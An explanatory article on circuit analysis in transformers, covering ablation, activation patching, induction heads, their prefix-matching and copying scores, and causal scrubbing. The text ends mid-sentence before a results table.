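# Circuit analysis as a research method: from a phenomenon in a transformer to a tested algorithm

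## Circuits and the four steps of finding one

Circuit analysis is a method for explaining how a neural network does something. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to describe the computations inside a trained network in terms people can follow. Most of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and later large language models. Developers design how a transformer is trained, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained model carries out. That procedure is encoded in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task of finding it to trying to turn a program's compiled binary back into readable source code.

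A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. That behaviour is the phenomenon the analysis is meant to explain.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). It predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every entry in that vocabulary. To do this, the model first looks up a vector for each token in the text, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one.

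Each layer then adds to that vector. For a single token position, the arithmetic is

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *f*(*l*)

where *h*(*l*) is the vector after layer *l*, *a*(*l*) is what the attention heads of that layer contribute and *f*(*l*) is what its MLP contributes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing of its own. Components take their input from it and add their output back to it, so whatever a component in layer 2 has added is still there in layer 9, unless something in between has cancelled it. For this reason a circuit diagram can connect two components that lie many layers apart.

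Attention heads move information from one token position to another. Several heads work in parallel in each layer, and the work of each head splits into two parts. The QK part (for "query" and "key") determines where the head attends. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including it; the dot product of query and key gives each position a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The OV part (for "output" and "value") determines what the head writes. With *x*(*j*) for the residual stream at position *j* and *A*(*i*, *j*) for the attention that position *i* pays to it, the head adds the following to the stream at position *i*:

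Σ*ⱼ* *A*(*i*, *j*) · *W*ₒ*W*ᵥ *x*(*j*)

The matrices *W*ᵥ and *W*ₒ don't depend on where the head attends, so a picture of its attention doesn't show what the head writes. Elhage and colleagues point out that some heads attend strongly to a particular token when nothing in the text matches. That token's value vector is small, so the head writes almost nothing.

Heads also build on one another. A later head can use what an earlier head wrote into the stream to compute its keys or queries, which changes where the later head attends.

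The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers act on each position separately, with two matrix multiplications and a non-linear function between them. They hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis because they are harder to interpret. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use often, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

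After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every vocabulary entry. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Rome" by 3, the model gives "Paris" about 20 times the probability of "Rome" (e³ ≈ 20), whatever the other logits are. Training reduces the loss, which for a single prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred.

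### Circuits, ablation and activation patching

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a network. Its nodes are features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, and its edges are the weights between them. In work on transformers, the nodes are usually whole attention heads and MLP layers instead, and an edge is a route by which one node's output enters another's input. Researchers can choose a finer division, with single neurons as nodes or a separate node for the same head at each token position. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with 32,000 edges. A researcher who proposes a circuit keeps a small fraction of these edges and claims that the rest hardly matter for the phenomenon.

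This is a claim about cause and effect, and observation alone cannot settle it. A component's activations (its output values on a given input) may well contain information that no later component uses, so researchers intervene.

Ablation replaces a component's output with something else, in order to remove what the component contributes, and then lets the rest of the model run as usual. The replacement matters a good deal:

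- Zero ablation puts in zeros. This is simple, but the component may never produce a zero vector in normal operation. Later layers then receive an input unlike anything in training, and the model may fail because of that disruption and not because it lacks the component's information.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many inputs. This is usually less disruptive, though the average can also be an abnormal value. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the case of outputs that lie on a circle: their mean is the centre, where no output ever falls.
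- Resample ablation puts in the component's output on some other input. That is a value the model really does produce. It also carries the other input's information into the run, so the result depends on which input the researcher picked.

Activation patching copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose the "clean" prompt is "The capital city of France is" and the "corrupted" prompt has Italy in place of France. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores all activations, then runs the clean prompt again with one head's activation replaced by the one from the corrupted run. If "Rome" becomes more likely relative to "Paris", that head carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

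Patching also works in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one. Rai and colleagues call this denoising, and call the direction described earlier noising. Noising shows whether the model needs a component, and denoising shows whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour, at least partly. The two can give different results, for example when two heads do the same job. Corrupting one head may then change very little, because the other still supplies the answer, while restoring either one may bring back most of the behaviour.

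The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Both prompts in the example ask for a capital, so comparing them cannot identify the components that establish that the answer is a city, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Path patching is a narrower technique that changes what one component receives from another and leaves every other route unchanged, so it can test a single edge. Terminology varies between papers, and some use "resample ablation" for the same procedure that others call patching.

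### The four steps

A circuit study has four main steps: identifying a phenomenon, choosing a number to measure it, hypothesising an algorithm that produces it, and testing whether the model runs that algorithm.

The phenomenon should be something the model does reliably. Rai and colleagues argue that if the model performs a task badly, the mechanism may be poorly formed or absent, leaving little to investigate. The phenomenon should also be narrow, because, as Conmy and colleagues observe, a vague behaviour leads to a mixture of circuits that is hard to interpret. In practice, the researcher writes a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour.

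To study a phenomenon such as "the model knows the capital of France", researchers need a proxy, a number they can measure in its place. Candidates include the probability of the right answer; the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer; and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved. Rai and colleagues generally recommend the logit difference, because it cancels out components that raise both logits equally, and because probability can fail to reveal components that push the right answer down. The logit difference does not suit every task. "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", for example, has dozens of acceptable continuations, so researchers have instead compared the total probability of the year endings above 17 with that of the rest.

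The choice of metric affects every later step. To find the relevant components, the researcher patches or ablates each candidate and checks whether the metric changes. A component that doesn't change it is left out of the circuit, whatever else it may be doing. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that search methods which optimise a single metric systematically miss "negative" components, which work against the correct answer.

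The researcher's hypothesis has to describe an algorithm, because a list of the components that matter doesn't explain how they produce the behaviour. It should set out a sequence of steps and specify which component performs each step, what that component reads from the residual stream, and what it adds. Ideas for the algorithm usually come from looking at attention patterns, or from multiplying a head's output by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' logits it raises. The researcher then derives predictions from the algorithm and intervenes on the model to test them. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the hypothesis, or sometimes the way the model was divided into components.

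### A repeated name, taken through the steps

Suppose each name in the text "Orla Venn and Tomas Holt arrived early. Everyone greeted Orla" is a single token, and a model predicts "Venn" as the next token. The phenomenon is that the model completes a phrase that appeared earlier in the text.

The number could be the logit of "Venn" minus the logit of "Holt", or it could be the loss on "Venn". The choice can change which heads end up in the circuit. For example, a head that raises the logits of all surnames in the text by the same amount would make "Venn" more probable and so lower the loss, but it wouldn't change the logit difference. A researcher who uses the loss would include this head in the circuit, while one who uses the logit difference would leave it out. Neither would be wrong, because they are asking different questions, and only the first researcher's question includes how the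 model comes to expect a surname from this text.

One possible algorithm uses two heads. At every position, a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and writes that token's identity into the stream, so the position of "Venn" carries the information "preceded by Orla". At the second "Orla", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions preceded by "Orla", so it attends to "Venn". Its OV part raises the logit of whichever token the head attends to, in this case "Venn". Alternatively, the later head might attend to any earlier surname, or the model might have learned in training that "Venn" often follows "Orla".

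Two scores measure how well the later head fits its assigned role. The prefix-matching score is based on the share of the head's attention that falls on the token after the earlier occurrence. A copying score measures how much the head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to.

For the test, the algorithm makes predictions that its rivals do not share:

- It should work on a sequence of random tokens that repeats, where no knowledge of names or grammar can help.
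- If the researcher ablates the early head, the later head should no longer find "Venn". Ablating other heads in the same early layer should leave its attention largely as it was.
- If the two surnames change places in the corrupted prompt, patching the early head's output alone should make little difference, since "Orla" still precedes the second token. Patching what the later head takes from that position through its OV part should shift the prediction towards "Holt".

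One can also ablate everything outside the two heads and see how much of the behaviour is left. Researchers call this quantity faithfulness.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The example produces three kinds of number, which papers do not always distinguish. A phenomenon measure describes the behaviour of the full model. An algorithm score compares one component with one step of the hypothesis. A test measure shows how well the whole hypothesis holds under intervention.

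| | Phenomenon measure | Algorithm score | Test measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the example | Logit of "Venn" minus logit of "Holt" | Share of the later head's attention that falls on "Venn" | Share of the logit difference left after ablating everything outside the two heads |
| What a high value leaves open | Which components produce the behaviour, and how | Whether the output depends on this head | Whether each head does what the hypothesis says |

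Part of the confusion arises because one quantity can serve two purposes. The logit difference is a phenomenon measure in the intact model, but in the ablated model it is used to calculate a test measure.

A component's algorithm score and the circuit's faithfulness can disagree. A head may attend to exactly the right token but write so small a vector that the prediction barely changes, so its algorithm score is excellent and its contribution negligible. A circuit can also be faithful when the proposed algorithm is wrong. Suppose the name to be repeated is the second token in every prompt of the dataset. A head that always attends to the second position, with no matching at all, would then preserve the whole logit difference. The circuit would contain the right components, but the error in the algorithm would show only on a prompt with the names in another place. Rai and colleagues therefore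 treat validating a hypothesis about a component and evaluating the finished circuit as separate tasks.

Algorithm scores are also proxies. Elhage and colleagues considered several formulas for measuring copying by a head, found that each could disagree with intuition in some cases, and chose one they did not consider perfect.

### Where the workflow came from

Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, developed the approach on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They wanted interpretability to make falsifiable claims, as natural science does. In their view, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen if its weights change. They gave seven lines of evidence for neurons that appear to detect curves, including tests on artificial images and a version of the circuit with hand-set weights that behaved much like the original.

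Elhage and colleagues, at Anthropic, extended the programme to transformers the following year. Older image networks have nothing like attention heads, so much of the paper develops the mathematics needed to analyse these heads, including the separation of QK from OV. The models studied were very small, with at most two layers and mostly no MLPs.

By 2023 several groups had found circuits in broadly the same way, and Conmy and colleagues described the method they shared. The researcher first chooses a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, then decides on the graph of components, then patches repeatedly to remove as many nodes and edges as possible, and finally explains what the remaining components do. Conmy and colleagues also automated the patching with an algorithm named ACDC. A person still has to choose the graph, the metric, the removal threshold and, where a task needs them, the corrupted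 prompts, according to the University of Cambridge lecture course *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

Sharkey and colleagues describe a different order for reverse engineering in general, in which researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then validate the descriptions. They can start without choosing a particular behaviour to explain. A study that begins with a phenomenon can find only what bears on the chosen task and metric. Beginning with a decomposition makes the study depend on having the right parts, and Sharkey and colleagues doubt that heads and neurons are the right parts, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. They see circuit discovery as one pipeline within their scheme and criticise it for relying on human-defined tasks. They also suspect it of "streetlight interpretability", the study of behaviours that researchers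 picked because they looked easy.

Sharkey and colleagues' order is stricter than the 2023 workflow in one respect, since a description counts as a hypothesis until it has passed validation. They consider it "regrettably" commonplace in the field to have treated hypotheses as conclusions.

### Whether to explore first

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) go further in *Position* and object to how such studies begin. They argue that recent interpretability research has favoured exploratory analysis of low-level circuits, "often without clear hypotheses", and propose starting with candidate algorithms. For finding a route through a network of connected points, known candidates include breadth-first search, which examines all near points before any distant one, and depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes. Each algorithm would involve different intermediate steps, which the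 researcher can look for in the model's attention patterns and internal vectors.

Starting from a list of hypotheses works well when the candidates are known, but it helps less when the model does something nobody has thought of. Olah and colleagues came across neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and to coarse patterns on the other, apparently to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. They had not expected such a feature and were at first confused by it, so it is unlikely to have been on a list of hypotheses. They defend exploration by citing the microscope, which scientists used little for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through it, including the first picture of a cell. The comparison holds for discovering features, since looking can show what is there. It is weaker for circuits, because a circuit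 is a claim about what causes what, and looking does not establish that.

Exploration and testing are compatible as long as researchers do not rely on the same evidence to suggest a hypothesis and to confirm it. Readers often cannot check this because, as Sharkey and colleagues remark, papers rarely show the loop of guesses and experiments that led to the final description. Readers therefore cannot see the discarded hypotheses or any metrics tried along the way. Elhage and colleagues do show that they switched to new evidence. They first present attention patterns on the opening paragraph of a novel and warn that one passage cannot justify much confidence. They then state a hypothesis and test it on repeated sequences of random tokens, which they chose as probably the hardest test available.

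## Induction heads and the prefix-matching score

Elhage and colleagues named the heads they had tested on repeated random tokens "induction heads". The following year, an overlapping group at Anthropic proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) that, besides copying sequences, these heads might be the mechanism behind most of what a transformer gains from a longer context. The study goes through all four steps of a circuit analysis, and researchers still use its scores.

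### The phenomenon and its proxy

A language model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones, because it has more text to draw on. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning. Many researchers use the same term for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues prefer the broader meaning because it does not depend on a choice of task, but they acknowledge that averaging over all kinds of text does not isolate any particular behaviour.

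Their proxy is the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = *L*₅₀ − *L*₅₀₀

where *L*₅₀ is the model's average loss on the 50th token of a text and *L*₅₀₀ its average loss on the 500th. They computed it from 10,000 texts of 512 tokens each. (The paper calls it the "in-context learning score" and sometimes subtracts in the opposite order. In the order above, a higher value means more benefit from context.) The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5.

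Olsson and colleagues chose positions 50 and 500 "somewhat arbitrarily". Position 500 is close to the end of a 512-token text. By position 50 the language and the type of document are usually clear, but most of the text is still to come. To check this choice, they plotted how fast the loss falls at every position, throughout training, and found the same abrupt change without singling out any pair of positions. Early in training the loss largely stops improving after about token 50, but later in training it keeps improving beyond that point. For the large models they also replaced position 500 with position 8,192, the last one the models can read, and varied the other position. Models of different sizes had nearly the same value whichever position they used.

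These checks make it unlikely that the main results depend on the choice of 50 and 500. They do not show whether a difference between two losses is a good measure of how much a model uses its context.

### The two-head algorithm

The hypothesised algorithm completes a pattern that Olsson and colleagues write as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text, and A has just appeared again, the model predicts B. This is the two-head algorithm from the "Orla Venn" example, with "Orla" as A and "Venn" as B. The earlier head marks the position of B as "preceded by A", and Olsson and colleagues call it a previous-token head. The later head, called the induction head, finds that position and raises the logit of B.

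The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it differs from a memorised table of common word pairs.

The algorithm also needs at least two layers of attention. A head computes its attention from the contents of two positions, the one it attends from and the one it attends to. In the first layer, the position of B contains no information about the token before it, so no head there can select B based on whether A precedes it. A one-layer transformer should therefore have no induction heads, a prediction Olsson and colleagues could test.

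### Scoring a head

In small models without MLPs, researchers can recognise an induction head from its weights. That analysis becomes much harder in large models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. The head has to attend to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one, which they call prefix matching. Its output also has to raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying. (The paper's wording of the first condition is muddled and, read literally, can point to a different position. Its gloss, that the head attends to the token induction would predict next, gives the intended meaning.)

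The tokens are random because, in ordinary text, a head will often attend to the right earlier word without matching anything, just by attending to words that could plausibly come next.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write the prefix-matching score as a formula. Take *s* random tokens, followed by the same tokens again without the last one. The score of a head is

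(1 / (*s* − 1)) · Σᵢ *A*(*s* + *i*, *i* + 1), for *i* from 1 to *s* − 1

Position *s* + *i* holds the second occurrence of token *i*, and position *i* + 1 holds the token that followed its first occurrence. *A* is the share of the head's attention from position *s* + *i* that goes to position *i* + 1.

Suppose *s* = 4 and the sequence is "lamp seven moss argue lamp seven moss". With invented attention weights, the calculation looks like this:

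| Position | Token | Where an induction head should attend | Attention paid there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | seven (position 2) | 0.80 |
| 6 | seven | moss (position 3) | 0.70 |
| 7 | moss | argue (position 4) | 0.60 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70. A head that attends only to the earlier occurrence of the current token, one place to the left of the token it should attend to, scores 0. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all the positions it can see scores (1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7) / 3 ≈ 0.17, which is high for a head that does no matching. Longer sequences fix this, and with 50 tokens the same head scores only about 0.014.

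Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated them four times after a start-of-text token. Later researchers have varied this procedure. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses two copies of 1,000 common tokens, and *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) uses 50 tokens and averages over 40 sequences.

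The cutoff varies even more. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, count every head that scores above 0.3 as an induction head. Şahin and colleagues report how many heads exceed 0.8, and the speech-recognition study takes the heads with the highest scores. The number of induction heads in a model therefore means little without the cutoff, and a ranking will produce a "top ten" for any model, even if none of those heads does prefix matching.

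For the copying score, Olsson and colleagues run a head on 25 random tokens and multiply its output by the unembedding matrix, which gives the head's direct effect on every logit. They subtract the average effect and set negative values to zero. They then compare the rise in the logit of the attended token with the rise across all tokens in the sample, and rescale the result. A score of 1 means the head raises only the logit of the token it attends to, and −1 means it raises only the logits of other tokens. They forgot to include the start-of-text token in this test, and warn that some heads can get abnormally low scores without it.

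### Checking the scores against the weights

Both scores measure what a head does on artificial input. Olsson and colleagues compared them with quantities computed from the weights alone to find out whether the scores also reflect how the head is built.

For copying, they used the matrix that describes how attending to each token changes the logit of every token. If its eigenvalues are mostly positive, the head tends to raise the logits of the tokens it attends to. They divided the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, and the result correlated well with the copying score.

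To study prefix matching, they isolated the part of the head's QK computation that reads from earlier previous-token heads. Positive eigenvalues in this part mean that the head prefers positions where the preceding token matches the current one. The sum of these eigenvalues also correlated well with the prefix-matching score.

They made these comparisons only in small attention-only models. In larger models, the evidence that a high score indicates the two-head algorithm is indirect. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a different algorithm with the same result, which they call pointer arithmetic. At the second A, an earlier head attends to the first A and copies its position in the text. The induction head then adds one to that position and attends to the token there. The attention pattern and the output are the same as in the original algorithm. Because the prefix-matching score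 measures only where a head attends, a head that uses pointer arithmetic can score just as high.

### An abrupt change early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and saved copies of each during training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference starts below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rises to about 0.4 nats and then stays there. For a large model, this window is perhaps 1–2% of training. In the same window, some heads' prefix-matching scores rise abruptly, and the overall loss curve has a visible bump. One-layer models never form induction heads, and their token-loss difference never rises much, as expected from the algorithm.

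Olsson and colleagues also compared the models' predictions for the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel before and after the change. Afterwards the models were better at completing the repeated phrase "The Dursleys", but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. They present the passage only as an anecdote, but the mistake is more informative than the improvement, because an induction head would produce this particular error, while almost any kind of learning could make a model better at a repeated name.

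The timing is still only a correlation. Olsson and colleagues suggest that at this point the models may learn more generally how to make a head in one layer use the output of a head in another. Induction heads would then form together with other mechanisms that need several heads, and those mechanisms could account for part of the improvement. The study also had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each large model, and two events are more likely to appear simultaneous with so few points in time to compare.

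### Making induction easier

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do induction. In what they call a "smeared key" model, each head mixes the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

new *k*ⱼ = *σ*(*α*) · *k*ⱼ + (1 − *σ*(*α*)) · *k*ⱼ₋₁

Here *k*ⱼ is the key at position *j*, and *σ*(*α*) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. If *σ*(*α*) is well below 1, the key at B's position contains information about A, so the head no longer needs a previous-token head to supply it.

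If induction heads cause the improvement, it should appear in one-layer models with smeared keys, and smearing might make it appear earlier in deeper models. Olsson and colleagues found that smearing the keys made the token-loss difference rise in one-layer models and rise sooner in two-layer models.

This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers changed one thing and observed the other. However, smeared keys give a head information about the preceding token, so other mechanisms that use it could benefit too. The smeared models also had only one or two layers, and Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence for large models as weak.

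### Removing heads

The most direct evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from saved copies of the small models. In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all of the token-loss difference.

The type of ablation affects what this result means. Olsson and colleagues recorded every head's attention pattern in the intact model, then ran the model again with one head's output set to zero and all the other heads forced to keep their recorded patterns. Ablating a previous-token head therefore could not change the attention pattern of the induction head that depends on it. This method makes it easier to measure what a head contributes through its own output, but it does not test the link between the two heads, which is the distinctive part of the algorithm. Redwood Research later tested the algorithm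 more closely with a method called causal scrubbing.

In small models with MLPs, the ablation results are harder to interpret. An MLP may combine the outputs of two heads but still work reasonably well with only one, so ablating each head separately makes both look unimportant. Ablating a head can also disturb neurons that never used its information. Olsson and colleagues also found two exceptions they could not explain. In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from ablating the others. In the six-layer attention-only model, ablating a head that was not an induction head changed the model's predictions much as undoing the abrupt change would have.

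"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" does not ablate heads in its full-scale models. The computation required grows faster than the size of the model, because a larger model has more heads to test and each test takes longer.

### When damage raises the score

Ablating most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, an apparent improvement in the model's use of context. Olsson and colleagues' explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of language or from earlier text. When an ablation damages the general knowledge, earlier text becomes useful for more tokens, and there is more of it at position 500 than at position 50.

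Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 at position 50 and 2.6 at position 500, a difference of 0.4. After an ablation, the losses are 3.4 and 2.8. The model predicts worse at both positions, but the difference has grown to 0.6.

The token-loss difference can therefore rise when the model learns nothing new from context, and it can also fail to reflect real learning. The smallest models that go through the abrupt change and the largest one all end up near 0.4 nats, although the large models predict better at every position. Olsson and colleagues found that large models gain nearly all of their advantage very early in a text, and most of it within the first ten tokens. By position 50 that advantage is present in both losses, so the subtraction removes it. They also point out that a loss that is already low is probably harder to reduce, so the same 0.4 nats may require more of a large model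 than of a small one. For the same reason, the flat line after the abrupt change does not show that the mechanism stayed the same for the rest of training.

Şahin and colleagues found a further problem by training two models with one billion parameters each. They trained one in the usual way. For the other, they left out the loss on every token that could be predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens, which was 31.7% of the training text. The ordinary model showed the familiar sudden rise in the token-loss difference, while in the other model the measure got worse during training. When the researchers recalculated it using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token, the ordinary model showed no sudden rise, and the two models did not differ significantly.

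On this evidence, the sudden rise mainly reflects copying. That makes the agreement between the two measures less surprising, which weakens the larger claim about induction heads. The prefix-matching score picks out heads suited to repeating earlier text, and the token-loss difference depends heavily on how well the model repeats earlier text. The result supports the idea that induction heads do much of the copying, but it provides little evidence about uses of context that involve no copying. Şahin and colleagues' altered model could still do few-shot tasks, which later studies attribute more to function vector heads than to induction heads. Şahin and colleagues' main comparison used one training run per method, though additional runs and a larger model showed similar trends.

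### Heads that match without copying

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads can do more than repeat text literally. They describe three heads from their 13-billion-parameter model:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests a pattern-matching head on lines such as "March snake: 0". The first word is a month or a colour, the second is an animal or a fruit, and the number depends on the combination. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. It often skipped lines that shared a word with the current one but belonged to another type.

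The translation head is harder to classify. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends to the word in an earlier language that corresponds to the next word in the current one. Its prefix-matching score is higher than that of the literal copying head, but its copying score is only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues still count it as an induction head, and guess that later layers have to process its output before it becomes the right word. If so, the low score is a failure of the measure, which includes only a head's direct effect on the logits and would largely miss such a contribution. Alternatively, the head may do something other than copying, and the definition of an induction head may be too broad. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

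Later work makes it more plausible that translation relies on a distinct kind of head. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy whole words or names consisting of several tokens. These "concept" heads tend to attend to the last token of the word, whereas an ordinary induction head attends to the next token to be copied. In Llama-2-7b, ablating the concept heads reduced accuracy on translation and synonyms but did not affect the copying of nonsense. Ablating the ordinary induction heads had the reverse effect. The two groups overlapped little, although some heads seemed to do both jobs. Olsson and colleagues' translation head may be one of these, since it also matches prefixes in random text.

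Other heads match prefixes but suppress copying. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores, which by their definition are not induction heads. Şahin and colleagues examined the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each of their models. Two of the ten made the correct token less likely in the ordinary model, compared with six in the model trained without a reward for copying.

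Researchers disagree about whether they need a copying score as well as a prefix-matching score. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) relies mainly on prefix matching because it finds a high correlation between that score and a head's effect on the correct logit. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses prefix matching alone, arguing that many heads copy to some degree, so a copying score separates induction heads less cleanly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) searched for the training texts that promote induction heads and found that a measure of attention alone performed worse than one that covered the whole head, which suggests looking at the head's output as well.

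Requiring a high score on both tests instead of one can considerably reduce the number of heads that count as induction heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) computes both scores for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and requires a head to be in the top 5% on each. About 51 heads pass each test, but only seven pass both. The cutoff may explain part of the gap, because the top 5% can include heads with low scores if most heads score close to zero. Even so, either test alone would have selected a very different set of heads.

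### How far the evidence reaches

Olsson and colleagues grade their own evidence by type of model, and separate the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning from the claim that they account for most of it:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
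| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Their case for large models rests partly on continuity with small ones. Every measurement they took looked similar in both, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same. They add that large models have many more heads and so can have mechanisms that small ones lack. A rating of "medium" may be generous for the majority claim, given what Şahin and colleagues found about the token-loss difference. The evidence that induction heads exist and copy text is much stronger.

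Independent researchers soon confirmed that induction heads exist. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the definition to public models, and Olsson and colleagues published his results with their paper. He found probable induction heads in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design, mostly from the middle layers onwards. When he repeated the opening paragraph of the Harry Potter novel, one head in GPT-2 XL attended from almost every token of the repetition to the token that had followed it in the original. A head in the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model did the same. Because the repeated text was ordinary prose, his examples rule out other explanations less well than random tokens would, but they do show that induction heads also occur outside Anthropic's models.

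A head's prefix-matching score does not measure how much the model depends on that head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines eight small open models, in which the highest-scoring head has a prefix-matching score between 0.869 and 0.978. Ablating that head significantly reduced copying in three of the models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Other heads may have performed the same function, as Olsson and colleagues had warned. Across the eight models, those with a higher top score benefited somewhat more from context, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

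A model can copy better with fewer induction heads. Godey and Artzi gave transformers an extra output component that can point to an earlier token and copy it directly. On short random sequences, their models had four induction heads, defined as heads scoring above the 0.3 cutoff, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models of the same size. Most of the modified models reproduced the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary models got worse as the distance between the two copies grew.

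## Testing the induction algorithm in a two-layer model

The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends, but not how the head finds that position. A team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated this for two induction heads in a small model. The model had two layers and no MLPs, and the two-head algorithm had the strongest support in models of this kind. The algorithm as usually described recovered only 35% of the performance that the heads provide, though this measure needs careful interpretation.

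### How causal scrubbing works

If a hypothesis about a circuit is right, many changes to the model's internal values should not affect its behaviour. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to make as many of these changes as possible at once and measure how much worse the model performs.

The researcher first draws the model as a graph of computations. A second, simpler graph states the hypothesis, and each of its nodes corresponds to a node of the first. The hypothesis then permits two kinds of replacement:

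- If the hypothesis says that one part does not matter to another, the second part can receive the first part's value from a randomly chosen input.
- If the hypothesis says that a part represents some feature, its activation can come from any other input on which that feature has the same value.

Suppose the model reads three numbers, and we hypothesize that one component checks whether the first number is greater than 3. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the component's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first. If we also hypothesize that the component ignores the other two numbers, those can come from still other inputs.

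The procedure works back from the output towards the input, making every replacement it can. If the hypothesis is right, the average loss should stay the same. When Redwood Research tested a model that checks whether parentheses balance, a single run combined up to 51 inputs.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than the usual measurement of faithfulness, which ablates only what lies outside the circuit. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that causal scrubbing intervenes on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit. This can take a lot of computation, because the method treats each path through the model separately and the number of paths can grow exponentially. Conmy and colleagues call the method impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses. Their own search program avoids the problem by considering only hypotheses in which a path either matters or doesn't.

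The induction experiments were similarly simple. The hypotheses specified which information reaches the induction heads and by what route, but not what each part computes from it. For each prediction, all the replacement values came from one other text.

### The usual description recovers 35%

The model had eight heads in each layer. The team used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and one previous-token head in the first. They then collected predictions from ordinary web text, keeping only those made at tokens where induction tends to help. They wanted to include cases where induction gives the wrong answer, because they also hoped to explain how the model decides when to use it.

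The intact model had a loss of 0.160 on these predictions. When the induction heads ran on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 represents what the two heads contribute by responding to the actual text, and the team scored each hypothesis by how much of it came back:

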